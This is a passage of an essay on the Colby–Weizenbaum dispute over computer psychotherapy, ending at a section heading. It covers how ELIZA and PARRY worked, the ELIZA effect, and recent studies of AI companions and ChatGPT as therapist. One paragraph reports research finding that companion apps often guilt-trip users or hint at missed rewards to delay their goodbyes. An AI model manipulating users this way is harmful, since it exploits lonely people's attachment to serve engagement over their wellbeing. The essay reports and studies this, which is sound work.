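# The Colby–Weizenbaum dispute over computer psychotherapy and today's AI therapy chatbots

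## What Colby and Weizenbaum disagreed about, 1966 to 1976

Kenneth Colby and Joseph Weizenbaum disagreed about whether computers should give psychotherapy. Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, held that a computer program could help people in distress who had little or no access to a therapist. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written ELIZA, one of the first programs to hold a typed conversation. He came to believe that nobody should hand therapy to a machine, however well it performed. Each man described his program in print early in 1966, and Weizenbaum set out his objection at length in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. People still cite both men in arguments about therapy apps and about turning to chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support.

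### Two collaborators and three programs

Colby came to computers from medicine. According to *The ELIZA Effect*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, he had been on the staff of a big state psychiatric hospital, where a patient might get one session with a therapist a month, if that. Decades later, in *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, he still introduced himself as a psychiatrist, not a linguist, who wanted programs to conduct psychotherapy. Weizenbaum came from industry. According to Mental Floss' *'Please Tell Me Your Problem'*, he was born in Berlin in 1923, and his family fled Nazi Germany in 1935. He served as an army meteorologist in the United States and in the 1950s helped General Electric design a computer for banks.

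Ed Feigenbaum, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, introduced Colby and Weizenbaum, who began as friends. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reprints the best evidence of their friendship, which comes from a paper Weizenbaum published in 1963. The paper describes SLIP, a set of routines that let ordinary programming languages handle lists of symbols, such as the words of a sentence. Weizenbaum wrote that some of SLIP's features came from trying to build a tool for behavioral scientists, and he thanked Colby and Feigenbaum for their "continuing and generous advice and support". He later wrote ELIZA in a version of SLIP, so Colby had some part in the tool used to build it, though the 1963 paper doesn't mention ELIZA or therapy.

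Retellings of the dispute often confuse three programs. ELIZA was a general program that could follow different scripts, and the DOCTOR script made it answer roughly like a Rogerian therapist, who follows the psychologist Carl Rogers in mostly reflecting the client's own words and letting the client lead. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, used the name DOCTOR for this one member of the ELIZA family. Colby developed a separate therapy program at Stanford and intended it for patients. Much of the confusion comes from witnesses who also call Colby's program "Doctor", including the writer Pamela McCorduck (2020) in *The Promise of the Doctor Program*. PARRY, which Colby introduced in 1971, simulated a paranoid patient and gave no therapy.

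### How DOCTOR produced a reply

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) includes a conversation between DOCTOR and a young woman and explains the rules behind it. When she types "You are not very aggressive" and adds that she thinks the program does not want her to notice, it answers, "What makes you think I am not very aggressive", which the rules in the paper produce.

1. *Keyword.* The program reads the message from left to right and looks up each word in the script's dictionary of keywords. "You" is a keyword.
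2. *Swapped pronoun.* The dictionary pairs "you" with "I", and the program makes the substitution as it reads. The text is now "I are not very aggressive".
3. *Decomposition rule.* Each keyword has a list of patterns, which the program tries in order. The pattern `(0 I remind you of 0)`, in which 0 stands for any number of words, does not fit. The next one, `(0 I are 0)`, does. It cuts the text into four parts: nothing, "I", "are", and "not very aggressive".
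4. *Reassembly rule.* The matching pattern has its own list of reply templates. The program takes `(What makes you think I am 4)` and puts the fourth part where the 4 stands.

Weizenbaum explained these rules with a different sentence, "You are very helpful", but they fit the published line exactly. It is unclear why the program ignored everything the woman typed from "but" onward. According to the paper, once the program has found a keyword, it discards everything after the next comma or period, but the printed line has neither at that point.

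After using a template, the program moved on to the next one in the list, so that similar remarks did not get the same reply twice in a row. Keywords could also have ranks. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" could outrank "I", and the program would ask "Who in particular are you thinking of". When a message contained no keyword, the program used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or "I see", or returned to an earlier message. For this purpose, it stored a reworded copy of a message whenever "my" was the top keyword. That would explain a striking exchange in the printed conversation, in which the woman types only "Bullies" and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there.

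The conversation is close to what the program did. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team ran the original code, found in Weizenbaum's archives, with the script from the 1966 paper. The restored program followed the printed dialogue except in two places, where the recovered code lacked a feature the script called for.

This procedure did not form any view of the patient. ELIZA stored a few messages and discarded the rest after answering them. Weizenbaum wrote that one of the program's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He chose the psychiatric interview because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum built ELIZA for research on conversation and did not intend it as treatment.

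### Colby's proposal and the shortage argument

Colby intended his program to treat patients. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) proposed it in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, which they called a preliminary communication and published in February, a month after the ELIZA paper. The program let a person type anything and tried to do what a therapist does. According to Selmi, Klein and colleagues (1982), in *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in the treatment of depression*, it asked questions, clarified, reflected feelings, rephrased and sometimes interpreted.

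In a passage reproduced by eMHIC, a digital mental health network, Colby and his co-authors wrote that a computer system designed for the purpose could handle "several hundred patients an hour". The human therapist would help design and run the system and "would not be replaced". But the job would change, since a therapist working face to face sees about one patient an hour and could not listen to several hundred. The paper also described the human therapist as an information processor, a phrase that Weizenbaum later criticized.

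Colby said he wanted such a system because there were too few therapists. In McCorduck's account, patients in state psychiatric hospitals might see a therapist once a month if they were lucky, and Colby reasoned that an artificial therapist they could use at any time would be an improvement, whatever its drawbacks. Others had similar ideas, and a group at Massachusetts General Hospital was doing similar work. When Weizenbaum objected that humans should listen to human troubles, Colby replied that this was exactly his point, since nobody was available to listen, and asked whether people should therefore be left in anguish.

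Colby had a second argument besides "better than no help". Selmi and colleagues report that in 1967 he called it dehumanizing to "herd" thousands of patients into those hospitals, and suggested that computers might offer a chance to *re*humanize them. Nine years later, Weizenbaum's book made dehumanization central to its case against Colby.

### The quarrel over credit

The dispute was partly about who had invented what before it was about ethics. McCorduck, who was Feigenbaum's assistant at Stanford in 1965, remembers that Weizenbaum was by then beginning to accuse Colby of having "ripped him off" with a program that was just a version of ELIZA. Colby objected strenuously. He granted that the two had collaborated briefly, but argued that he had put real, if primitive, psychiatric skills into his program and was trying to make it practical, while Weizenbaum had made no improvements to ELIZA,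 which was only a toy.

McCorduck then suggests that Weizenbaum "turned to moralizing", perhaps because his complaint about credit was getting nowhere. She is open about having agreed with Colby, and she made what she calls a determined enemy of Weizenbaum when she later published *Machines Who Think*, a history of artificial intelligence (AI). Her account is valuable because she was there, but she was a partisan writing half a century later, and her explanation of his motive is only a guess. Even if it were right, it would not count against his objection.

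The printed record does not clearly favor either man. The 1963 acknowledgment confirms that Colby was advising Weizenbaum before ELIZA existed, but it was for help with a programming tool. The charge that Weizenbaum never improved his program does not hold beyond the summer of 1967, when he described a version of DOCTOR that could interpret "maybe" as a no in one part of a conversation and as a yes in another. This improved how the program handled context but did not make it a better therapist, which was presumably what Colby cared about.

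### The dehumanization objection

By 1976 Weizenbaum's case no longer depended on who had copied whom. He stated it most compactly that April in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976). McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had written a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book and attributed its positions to "new left" politics. Weizenbaum began by saying that they both thought psychotherapy should sometimes take place and that computers should not do tasks nobody should do at all. According to his summary of the review, McCarthy could not see what objection there could be to machine therapy if it cured people.

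Weizenbaum replied by comparing machine therapy to lobotomy, the operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. Lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, he wrote, but it harms both the patient and the surgeon. The comparison is harsh, and it doesn't establish that machine therapy resembles brain surgery. But it does show that curing people isn't enough to justify a treatment, since McCarthy would presumably also have wanted to know what harm the cure had done.

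Weizenbaum worried most about how computer therapy would affect the patient's picture of himself. He wrote that nobody should lead a patient into a situation that forces or even encourages him to regard himself as a mere object, and he feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image". This, he said, was basically his objection. He made a similar point about practitioners, using the example of surgeons, who spend years seeing patients as things to cut and sew. Many of them, he wrote, end up seeing everyone that way, themselves most of all. He added that similar remarks applied to other professions, but left the reader to draw the parallel with therapists. It is not hard to draw for a therapist who designs and runs a system that treats hundreds of people an hour. Weizenbaum also believed that machine therapy would spread a picture of human beings that would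 do too much harm to the whole culture.

Weizenbaum accepted that a professional need not attend to the whole person at every moment. A surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance, and Weizenbaum thought a clinical attitude was necessary in many situations, as long as the surgeon still held "somewhere in his inner being" a perception of the patient as a whole person. A program has no such perception. A defender of Colby's proposal would naturally ask whether the human supervising the program could hold it on the program's behalf, but Weizenbaum did not discuss this.

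### "Cannot" and "should not"

Weizenbaum wrote in his book that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain. He argued that a computer learns about the world by a different route from a human being, and that its intelligence must therefore remain alien to a certain range of human affairs. He was not predicting that machines would fail at therapy, but two reviewers read the book as setting limits on what computers could do. McCarthy's review listed, as a main point of the book, the claim that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), in a review he sent to the *New York Times*, likewise took Weizenbaum to be predicting that no computer would ever match human creative imagination to any significant degree.

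In 1977 he went further in public. "Love and loneliness have to do with the deepest consequences of our biological constitution," he told the *New York Times*, as quoted by Mental Floss, and he added that understanding of that kind is "in principle impossible for the computer". This does not contradict the book, because an unlimited intelligence might still lack one kind of understanding. It is much harder to reconcile with what Weizenbaum argued in 1967, which was that no human being fully understands another either, that there is no absolutely reliable test of understanding, and that talk of a machine's understanding always refers to some purpose. Someone who says that machines will never understand certain ideas, he wrote, can mean at most that they will not understand them tolerably well, because the ideas relate to objectives the speaker judges inappropriate for machines. By that standard,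 his 1977 statement is partly a judgment about which purposes suit machines.

A program that made people better would refute the claim that machines *cannot* do therapy, but not the claim that they *should not*. Weizenbaum did not always keep the two claims separate. He told McCarthy that he could not see how a computer system could "cure" people in a "sufficiently encompassing interpretation of that word". If "cure" includes coming away with an undamaged picture of oneself, and if machine therapy always damages that picture, then machines cannot cure anyone. In that case, the "cannot" follows from the ethical objection rather than from any limit on computing.

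In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan made the most careful attempt to lay out Weizenbaum's argument. He gave it two premises: that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems. Together they are meant to show that it is wrong to give computers tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan had doubts about the moral premise, writing that "whole person" is not a simple idea and that we sometimes want to be anonymous, as when we vote. He also warned that the view, pushed to extremes, would rank the worst human decision maker above the best possible program.

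Weizenbaum's surgeon partly answers the example of voting, since a voter is anonymous only for a moment and nobody invites him to think of himself as a thing. The warning about bad human decision makers is harder to answer. A careless or contemptuous therapist can also teach patients to see themselves as objects, and Weizenbaum himself says that whole professions drift that way. Buchanan's version also bases "should not" on "cannot", which the April reply does not quite do. The reply's main objection is to what the treatment does to people, and a program with excellent understanding might do it too.

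Lederberg found one argument in the book persuasive. Compassion and judgment, he wrote, draw on a lifelong experience of having been human, "in a word, of having shared love", and machines are unlikely to have that experience and should not have it. He thought the rest of the book was mainly repeated assertions of personal faith. The argument he accepted supports keeping people responsible for moral decisions, and on its face it supports human therapists too, but it doesn't address state hospital patients who have no human therapist.

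### Does "better than no help" answer the objection?

The shortage of therapists answers Weizenbaum's objection only in part, and how far depends on which harm is in question. For harm to the patient, the argument is quite strong if we use the comparison Colby wanted in 1967, between a patient with a program and a patient whom the hospital had more or less abandoned. If neglect on a crowded ward also teaches people that they are objects, then it harms their self-image too, and a program might be better for them even by Weizenbaum's measure. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum discusses what machine therapy does to those who receive it, but not the shortage or what happens to those who receive nothing.

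Without that step, though, "better than no help" assumes that what the program gives is help, which Weizenbaum denied. The argument also barely addresses harm to therapists or to the culture, because that harm would fall on people who never used the program. Each patient could benefit while everyone else was worse off. The shortage justifies machine therapy for people who would otherwise go without, but a system that handles several hundred patients an hour is cheap per patient, and the argument doesn't rule out a hospital giving it to people who could have seen a human therapist.

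Evidence could settle much of this dispute. To test Colby's claims, researchers can count the people who lack a therapist, compare patients who use a program with patients on a waiting list, and check hospital records to see whether human staff disappear once the program arrives. Weizenbaum's central premise is also more testable than Lederberg's phrase about personal faith suggests. He said that machine therapy *necessarily* induces the self-image of an object. Researchers could ask patients how they see themselves before and after therapy, and a few clear cases of people who improved without coming to see themselves as objects would refute "necessarily". The weaker claim that the damage is common could still be true, but testing it would take more patients. Therapists who run such systems could answer similar questions about how they see their patients.

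The claim about culture is much harder to check, because there is no second culture to compare. Lederberg argued from history instead. Supporters of the most savage tyrannies he could find, including Nazism, were sure that human life contains a unique vital force, and believed that their own people or creed had more than an equal share of it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a mechanical picture of human beings leads to atrocity, but it barely addresses the less extreme possibility that people come to expect less of one another.

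Other premises are value judgments. No trial can determine whether relief from symptoms counts as a cure if it comes with a poorer idea of oneself, or how much relief for people in distress now would justify a loss spread across everyone later. Colby and Weizenbaum would probably still have disagreed about these questions even if they had all the data.

In 1976 Colby and Weizenbaum had almost no data. Selmi and colleagues note that nobody had tested ELIZA in a clinic. Weizenbaum did not think it ethical to try. Colby's program had done poorly when first tried. His own team reported in 1966 that almost everyone who used it felt annoyed or frustrated because the computer so often failed to answer pertinent questions.

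## DOCTOR's users, the ELIZA effect and AI companions

Colby's first users were mostly annoyed, but some of Weizenbaum's took to DOCTOR at once. The best known is his secretary, who tried the program and then asked him to leave the room. Her one request is weak evidence that people will confide in almost any machine that replies to them, though writers now cite it as early proof. Weizenbaum also didn't always tell the story the same way.

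### The secretary's request

In Weizenbaum's 1967 account, the secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to talk with it. He wrote that of course she knew it was a machine. She typed a few sentences as he watched, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He presented this as a success because it showed how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. But he wanted later versions of the program to reveal their misunderstandings instead of hiding them.

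Weizenbaum tells much the same story in the introduction to his 1976 book, which the programmer Avdi Grimm (2023) reads aloud on a podcast, but he draws a different lesson from it. The secretary now illustrates one of three shocks that came with DOCTOR's fame, which was how quickly and deeply people became involved with the program. The others were that psychiatrists such as Colby wanted to automate therapy, and that many people thought ELIZA had shown how to make computers understand language in general. From people's involvement with the program, Weizenbaum concludes that very short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The secretary is an odd example of delusion, because in both versions she knows she is talking to a program.

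In a spoken version of the story, played by 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says that he asked her to his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder. Asking for a turn would suggest that she was curious about the program, but in this version her boss was watching her answer a psychiatrist's questions, which gave her an obvious reason to ask him to leave, whatever she thought of the machine.

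Weizenbaum's other evidence has the same weakness. When he suggested rigging the system so that he could read everyone's conversations, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts, which he took as clear evidence that they were treating the computer as a person. But people also object when someone reads their diary, without thinking the diary is a person. Weizenbaum also reported in 1967 that he told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. Some of the intimacy may have come from people following these instructions.

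The anecdote shows that a person can know a program is a program and still want to be alone with it, but not how common this was or what the secretary believed about DOCTOR. She left no account, and there is no record of anyone asking her. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later complained that he treated the episode as evidence of stupidity and missed the human need in it. Miriam's reading is at least as plausible as his, though both are guesses.

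### The edited dialogue

Berry and Ciston (2024), who belong to a team studying ELIZA's archives, think the secretary and the "young lady" of the printed dialogue, who talks about her boyfriend and her father, may be two different people, though many writers assume they are the same. They are not sure that the young lady existed. In a version of the conversation they found, dated 22 March 1965, she answers the program's sympathy with "He's right", where the 1966 paper has "It's true". Asked whether coming there will help, she hopes to get along with her father. In the 1966 paper she says that she needs some help and hopes to get along with her mother, who doesn't appear in the archive version. Hand-edited records indicate that someone tidied the text before publication.

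Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations, and they speculate that the woman was a composite or even a running joke at MIT. But an informant who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told them that Weizenbaum's secretary had demonstrated ELIZA and was the original young lady. In August 2024 they added that they believed they knew her name and were debating how to acknowledge her.

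The restored program gives nearly the same replies, so the editing is little reason to doubt the program's side of the dialogue. But the human side is poor evidence of how an unhappy person behaved with DOCTOR.

### Satire, warning or research tool?

According to an article carried by eMHIC, Weizenbaum made ELIZA "as satire". *Joe and Eliza*, published in Invention & Technology, describes him creating it because he was wary of the artificial intelligence enthusiasts down the hall. Korducki (2025) writes in *This 1960s Chatbot Was a Precursor to AI* that Weizenbaum regretted it almost immediately.

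Shrager argues instead that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people talk with machines. The title of the 1966 paper calls it a program "for the study of" such communication, and the paper proposes experiments. Researchers could let people believe that a human was typing the replies, then make the program worse in controlled steps and see when they stopped believing it. Or they could tell people it was a machine and ask what the conversation led them to believe about it. Shrager also cites a draft outline, signed by Weizenbaum, that opens with the idea that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said. Weizenbaum never carried out this research, but a group at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study two-person conversation because it held one of the speakers constant.

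The paper's tone fits this account better than it fits a warning. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* says this realization alarmed him, but in the paper he calls it a striking form of Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, and asks how to make the experiment more rigorous. Even in 1967 he wrote that the work might conceivably lead to therapeutic developments, though he would not pursue them. He expected technical problems to delay Colby's plan for a very long time, and raised no moral objection to it there.

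Weizenbaum was already skeptical of artificial intelligence when he built ELIZA. In a 1962 article titled "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a program that played the board game gomoku, he wrote that anyone who writes such a program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. He later described ELIZA to McCorduck as a caricature of a therapist's conversation. *ELIZA Reanimated* leaves open whether ELIZA was "a bit of an anti-AI". Most likely, he built it to study how programs fool people. That would make ELIZA partly a criticism of AI, but it doesn't show that he was criticizing therapy.

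The recovered code also favors Shrager's reading. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), introducing their book *Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026), count at least five major versions of the program and describe scripts unrelated to therapy. One taught arithmetic, another dealt with Barry Spacks's poetry about Belsen, and a third parodied Nixon. Later versions could run several scripts at once, and teachers at MIT and Harvard taught with the system, although the code for those versions is lost. These other uses, especially the arithmetic lessons, make it unlikely that ELIZA was built to satirize psychotherapy.

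The code also explains why DOCTOR ignored the second half of the woman's remark that it was not very aggressive "but I think you don't want me to notice that". The program treated "but" as a break, like a comma or a period, and discarded the words after it, which were the most personal thing she said. Readers who find its reply tactful or a little evasive are reading those qualities into it.

### Three beliefs in one effect

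Computer scientists call this habit the ELIZA effect. Berry and Ciston quote two definitions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words strung together by computers. In 1997 the sociologist Sherry Turkle described a more general tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are, in which we "project our own complexity onto the undeserving object". Both definitions compare what people attribute to a program with what it has, so the effect can shrink if programs get better, even if people don't change.

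The term also covers at least three beliefs: that the program understands the words, that it feels something, and that it cares about the user. One can be true without the others. A bored clerk, for example, may understand every word of a complaint without caring about the person making it. All three beliefs were false of DOCTOR, so there was little reason to separate them, but there is reason to do so with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language.

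Weizenbaum set a practical standard for understanding in 1967, writing that we feel understood when the other party asks relevant questions and finally answers ours. He thought some of his later scripts met it, including one that calculated areas and asked whether a ball was a sphere. A language model meets it much more easily. If a user describes a quarrel with her sister, the model can keep track of who said what and ask about a detail that doesn't fit. Current models also handle changes of direction and references to earlier remarks much better than ELIZA did, although Shrager wrote in 2024 that language models were essentially as lost as ELIZA in both cases. A user who thinks a chatbot has followed her story is usually right, at least for the purpose of talking it over.

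Lucy Suchman, who has studied human-machine communication since the 1980s, argues in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (2026) that people in conversation work together to make themselves understood as they deal with whatever comes up in an open world they share. In her view, nobody can translate that ability into digital input, the only kind a computer can use, so the difference between people and machines has remained through every change of technique since ELIZA.

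The opposing view is that a mind doesn't need any particular sense to form concepts. Bender (2026) traces this argument to a 2021 blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who drew on the writings of Helen Keller and of Daniel Kish, who is blind. She also finds it in a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. She objects that comparing language models to blind and deafblind people can't show that the models have inner lives or relationships, and that the comparison dehumanizes those people.

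Keller's case doesn't weaken Suchman's argument much either. Keller could neither see nor hear, but she shared a world with her teacher, who was in the room with her and taught her words by touch. Suchman's position is harder to apply to typed conversation. Two people who know each other only by letter also have nothing but text, and a language model can ask what a user meant and correct itself. The letter writers do have human lives to write about, and this may be what she thinks the machine lacks. That lack probably matters little when someone wants help wording an apology, but a good deal when a therapist ought to notice that a patient has stopped washing.

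**Feeling.** The evidence on whether chatbots feel has changed less. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined 13 perspectives on consciousness with experts' judgments about whether a system has features such as a representation of itself. They found that the evidence counts against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively, and much less strongly than for ELIZA. Under some of the perspectives, the evidence favors their being conscious. The results depend on which theories the experts find plausible, and the team urges caution about the exact probabilities. The belief that a chatbot feels is therefore still poorly supported, but it is no longer the plain error it was with DOCTOR. A chatbot's own claims to have feelings are weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing can produce "I missed you" whether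 or not it felt anything.

In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that he had thought a helper must share in the other person's experience of a problem and understand it through empathy. If caring requires this, a program that feels nothing can't care. In a weaker sense, a program cares if it reliably acts for the user's good, which people can check without a theory of consciousness. Some companion apps do badly by this standard. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 messages in which users of six popular apps said goodbye. More than a third of the time, the companion tried to delay the exit by making the user feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something, or using another tactic. Weizenbaum had also designed DOCTOR to keep the conversation going, though he had no product to sell. A user who takes a companion's plea to stay as affection may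 be misreading a feature that serves the company.

### What attachment does to people

A mistaken belief about a chatbot might still be harmless, or even comforting. Researchers now have much better evidence on this question than Weizenbaum did.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials, run by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The team had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly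 increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence compared with open-ended ones. The lower dependence fits poorly with the view that people become dependent on chatbots by confiding in them.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Critics of chatbots would expect this result, but it is the weakest part of the trial because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Lonely people may have used it more. The trial also can't show whether participants would have been better off without a chatbot, because all of them had one.

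In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) automatically analyzed more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. Harm in a group that small could easily go unnoticed in an average over all users.

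The best evidence of benefit comes from experiments on short-term loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of use, people also felt less lonely after their sessions. Feeling heard best explained the relief. This reaction alarmed Weizenbaum, but in these experiments it did people some good, at least for the day.

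It is less clear whether the relief lasts or reaches the people who most need it. Zhang, Zhao, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, and read chats that 244 of them donated. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, and companionship use was associated with lower well-being. The association was stronger for people who used the service intensively, disclosed more about themselves and had little human support. A survey like this can't show whether the chatbots made anyone unhappy, but its findings don't support offering them to isolated people as a substitute for human company.

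Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing cause and effect. In trials with more than 3,500 people, they adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and randomly assigned participants to the different versions. Users saw relationship-seeking versions as more like a friend and less like a tool. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. However, a month of use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health.

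## Can a program treat patients? From PARRY to Woebot and language models

Nobody offered the chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trials as treatment. Colby did want programs to treat people, but his best-known experiments tested whether experts could tell a simulated patient from a real one. He built the simulated paranoid patient, PARRY, after his therapy program frustrated its first users. Experts who read PARRY's interviews could not tell it from a real patient. Some recent tests of ChatGPT as a therapist share a weakness with these experiments.

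### How PARRY chose a reply

PARRY had an internal state that a rude or kind remark could change. DOCTOR stored some of the user's sentences but had no such state. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) reports that PARRY first classified each message as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolent messages that threatened mental harm, such as an insult or "You belong in a hospital", raised a variable called anger. Those that threatened physical harm, such as an interviewer's question about whether the Mafia knew the patient was there, raised one called fear. A third variable, mistrust, depended on the other two. Benevolent and neutral messages lowered all three.

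PARRY then picked a reply from lists of sentences the team had written in advance, based on the message, the topics discussed so far and the levels of the three variables. If the interviewer said something humiliating when the anger variable was already high, the reply might come from a list of hostile counterattacks, such as "Do you know what you are doing?" The same remark in a calmer interview could get a milder answer. DOCTOR also varied its answers, but only by moving to the next template on a list.

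The team made two versions. In the strong version, the variables rose faster and the simulated patient had delusions about the Mafia, while in the weak version the patient was suspicious but not delusional. Neither version kept any information from one interview to the next.

### What the judges were asked

Colby's team ran several experiments, and retellings often merge them.

| Judges | Task | Result |
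|---|---|---|
| 8 psychiatrists who interviewed by teletype and 33 who read transcripts | Rate how paranoid each patient was | 15 rated PARRY higher, 20 rated the human patient higher, 6 gave a tie |
| 41 psychiatrists | Pick out the human from two transcripts | 21 right (51%) |
| 67 computer scientists | The same | 32 right (48%) |
| 69 psychiatrists | The same, but with PARRY's sentences chosen at random | 34 right (49%) |

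Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) describe the rating experiment in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*. Nobody told the interviewers that one of their two patients might be a program. The team read the nearly even overall result as evidence that PARRY resembled the patients, but it combines opposite errors from two versions of the program, which roughly cancelled out. Of the 17 judges who saw the strong version, 11 rated it more paranoid than the human patient and only two rated it less so. Of the 24 who saw the weak version, 18 thought the human patient more paranoid. The team could evidently raise and lower the program's paranoia, which was one of the team's aims, but neither version matched the patients closely.

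Judges had to say which patient was human only in the later experiments. They did no better than chance, although with 41 psychiatrists the result also fits a true success rate of almost two in three. The judges also had only transcripts of other people's interviews. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing could question it directly, because its grasp of language and ideas was too limited. Even in the interviews they used, PARRY had some help with language, because a team member corrected the spelling in the psychiatrists' questions before the program received them.

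The strongest evidence against the human-or-machine test came from a random version of PARRY. *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter of Colby's book on PARRY, describes this program, which produced PARRY's sentences in random order whatever the interviewer typed. Psychiatrists could not tell it from a patient either. Colby concluded that when a poor model passes, "it strongly suggests the test is weak". He preferred to have judges rate patients and programs on particular qualities. On a scale of 0 to 9 for disordered thinking, the random version averaged 5.94, PARRY 3.78 and human patients 2.99. PARRY's rules for choosing a reply therefore made a difference that the human-or-machine test had not detected.

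### Why passing for a patient is not treatment

A paranoid patient is an unusually easy role for a program because its mistakes can be taken for symptoms, an excuse a therapist doesn't have. In one interview, a psychiatrist asked "How do you mean?" and PARRY replied "Shouldn't I be?", which didn't answer the question. The psychiatrist remarked only that the question hadn't worked too well. When he next asked why the patient had brought up the underworld, PARRY asked what information he had on it, and the psychiatrist took this for a kind of evasiveness common in paranoia. But PARRY's mistakes didn't always pass for paranoia. Three clinicians who tried early versions diagnosed brain damage because the program so often missed the point of what they said.

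A therapist, unlike a simulated patient, also has to leave the other person better off. None of the PARRY experiments measured that, and Colby did not claim they did. As a strong future test, the 1971 paper proposes finding ways to treat the model's paranoia that would then work on patients, but it says this was "still some distance away".

He was more specific in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974), where he answered colleagues' objections. One was that PARRY was useless to patients. Colby replied that students could practice on it for hours before they interviewed a person, and learn which remarks made a patient withhold information or break off the interview. PARRY was based on the theory that paranoid thinking is a way of warding off humiliation, and he thought this theory suggested a treatment. Therapists might desensitize patients to humiliation as they already did to anxiety, though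 this would need clinical evaluation. He answered the charge that PARRY was a conjurer's trick by saying that it did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being a person because it knew too little. This modest claim neither strengthens nor weakens the case he made for machine therapy in 1966.

### ChatGPT's replies and therapists' replies

In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with the program in the therapist's role. They used 18 short scenes from couple therapy. Thirteen experts, most of them clinical psychologists, each wrote replies to half of the scenes, knowing they were competing with ChatGPT, and then voted on which replies to the other half should be used. ChatGPT 4.0 answered the same scenes from a detailed prompt about good therapy, and the researchers chose its best replies. For each scene, 830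 American adults saw one of the two replies at random, guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written it, and rated it.

Readers recognized the therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2%. Recognition varied widely between scenes, with 78% of readers recognizing the therapist in one and only 33% in another. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35, which covered qualities such as understanding and whether a good therapist would say this.

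The researchers call this difference large, but another one they found was much larger. Replies that readers *believed* a therapist had written averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8. Hatch and colleagues suggest that readers may dislike the idea of a machine therapist. But readers may also have assumed that a reply they liked must be human, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random. ChatGPT's replies were also almost twice as long as the therapists'. In a separate automated analysis of the wording, ChatGPT's advantage in empathy was no longer reliable once the researchers allowed for length and parts of speech.

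These ratings leave out most of what happens in therapy. The couples were invented, and fewer than a fifth of the readers had ever been in couple therapy. The therapists could not ask questions or notice that one partner had gone quiet. There was also no follow-up, so the experiment gives no evidence that anyone improved. The team acknowledges that each reply is only a hypothetical snapshot. The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT can write what people expect a therapist to say, which is a real part of the job and one that DOCTOR could do only by reusing the patient's own words.

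### Trials that measured symptoms

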